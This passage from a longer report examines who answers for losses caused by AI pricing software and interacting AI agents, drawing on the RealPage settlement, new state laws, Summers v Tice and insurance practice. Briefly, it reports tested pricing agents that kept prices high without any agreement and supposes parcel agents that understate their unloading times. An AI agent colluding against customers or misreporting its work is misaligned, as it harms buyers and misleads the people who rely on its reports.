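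American authorities have done more in pricing than in any other area to make someone answer for a learned rule. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the software used competing owners' private data to keep rents high.

Under the settlement the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged owners from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing in the settlement. In a separate lawsuit by renters, 26 companies agreed during 2025 to pay more than $140 million, including $50 million from the apartment manager Greystar.

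The RealPage settlement is a practical example of limiting a rule that nobody can read. Its terms restrict what data the model may be trained on and what data it may use when it sets a price. An outsider can check both restrictions without interpreting the model's weights.

Since January 2026, California's AB 325 has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The definition covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, so a formula on paper could qualify as easily as a neural network. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 targets landlords who set residential rents through software that coordinates them.

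Both states target a shared tool. Sharing a tool does not always violate federal law. In August 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Gibson v Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The hotel guests who sued did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested fall even further outside these laws, because they kept prices high without any agreement. Federal law punishes competitors for charging similar high prices only if they agreed to do so. Failing the regret audit would not by itself put a seller in breach of either state's statute. Customers would pay the higher prices and nobody would be legally responsible, which is probably the clearest case of a responsibility gap in current law. Legislators could close the gap by making the pattern of prices itself unlawful,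 but the ban would also cover sellers whose software is merely bad at pricing.

### Agents from different makers

When several companies' agents contribute to a loss, a court must decide how to divide it. According to the law firm Wiggin, the four British regulators' earlier foresight paper warns that autonomy, opaque interactions and "cascading errors may make it harder to establish responsibility". Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that, under the paper's division of duties, model providers should monitor their models and be able to intervene in an emergency, system providers should adapt the models to their context, and deployers should oversee them in operation. A claimant could use such a list to show which company neglected its part.

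Suppose the parcel agents had understated their unloading times, so that more than one party was at fault. A court puts the furniture firm's loss at $50,000 and assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the landlord, 20 per cent to the software company, 20 per cent to parcel firm A and 10 per cent to parcel firm B. Parcel firm A then goes bankrupt and pays nothing.

| Method | Landlord pays | Software company pays | Parcel firm B pays | Furniture firm receives |
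|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by fault | $25,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint liability, after the others settle up | $31,250 | $12,500 | $6,250 | $50,000 |
| Presumption against the landlord, with no proof against the others | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |

If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim loses the bankrupt firm's share. Under joint liability, the furniture firm can collect everything from any solvent defendant, which must then recover the other defendants' shares from them. Parcel firm B, with a tenth of the fault, might have to pay $50,000 first. The EU's directive uses joint liability where several companies are liable for the same damage. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

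Dividing responsibility by fault also requires somebody to work out each party's share. Programs that search agents' logs for the source of a failure are still too unreliable to do this for a court.

A presumption avoids this by making one party pay unless it proves that another was responsible. American courts have used one since *Summers v Tice* in 1948. Two hunters had carelessly fired in a third man's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose it was. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his. Both hunters had been careless, though, and that can't be assumed of every agent at a loading bay.

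For AI agents, the natural party to presume against is the orchestrator, whoever runs the system that assigns work or slots to the others' agents. At the bay this is the landlord, who holds the allocation records, can change the rule and can exclude an agent that cheats. The furniture firm has none of these powers. The presumption would also give the landlord a reason to keep good records, because it couldn't pass on any of the loss without them.

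The presumption fits some arrangements badly. If a customer's personal agent hires a hotel's agent and an airline's agent to arrange a trip, the customer is in a sense the orchestrator, but shouldn't have to prove which company's software went wrong. A better rule would apply the presumption only to businesses that provide orchestration as a service. That rule still wouldn't help in an open environment, where agents meet without anyone in charge. Orchestrators might also admit only agents from large, well-known makers, which would shut out small firms with good agents.

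Parties can settle much of this in advance. The law firm Ashurst recommends that organisations map their supply chains and allocate responsibility clearly by contract. A rule can also define blame, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for cars that break its minimum distance. At the bay, a clause could make a firm liable for any delay caused by its agent misstating an unloading time. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, and a small firm usually has to accept the division of liability that the landlord's lawyers have drafted.

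### Insurance, and whoever can be found

Insurance can separate paying the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer has the money and experts needed for a dispute over software, which injured people usually lack.

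Learned rules are awkward to insure because many customers may use the same one. Suppose 1,000 bays each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a $50,000 loss. The insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, it will usually pay between about $200,000 and $800,000, which it can plan for. If every bay runs the same network and all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $50 million in one year in a hundred. The average is still $500,000, but a small insurer would not survive the bad year. Hand-written code that everyone copies carries the same risk.

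Insurers have become wary of generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. A landlord whose general liability policy contains the exclusion might discover after an accident that the policy doesn't cover harm caused by the firms' language-model agents.

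Critics object that strict liability falls on whoever can be found, who may not be the party that could have prevented the harm. In the lawsuit over Lido, for example, the plaintiff named well-known investment firms, while thousands of other token holders were anonymous, scattered or not worth suing. If identifiable parties always pay, operators benefit from staying anonymous, and careful operators who can be identified lose business to careless ones who can't.

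The objection is strongest when the identifiable party has no power over the rule, such as a passive investor who can't retrain a network. It is much weaker against the landlord, who can change the rule, refuse an agent entry and charge for the risk. Holding the landlord liable even without fault can do some good, because the landlord will look for precautions that cost less than the claims. Lawmakers could therefore make whoever controls the rule strictly liable, and let whoever pays recover from others who were at fault.

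The landlord can also make sure that the other parties can be found. Before admitting an agent, the landlord could require proof of $100,000 in insurance and the name of a person or company that answers for the agent. The $500 deposit in the bay's smart contract covers fines for overstaying, but it is far too small to cover the furniture firm's loss. These requirements keep out anonymous operators, but they also cost honest ones money. For a self-employed driver who uses the bay twice a week, insurance at $600 a year would add nearly $6 to the cost of each visit, and the driver might decide to unload in the street instead.
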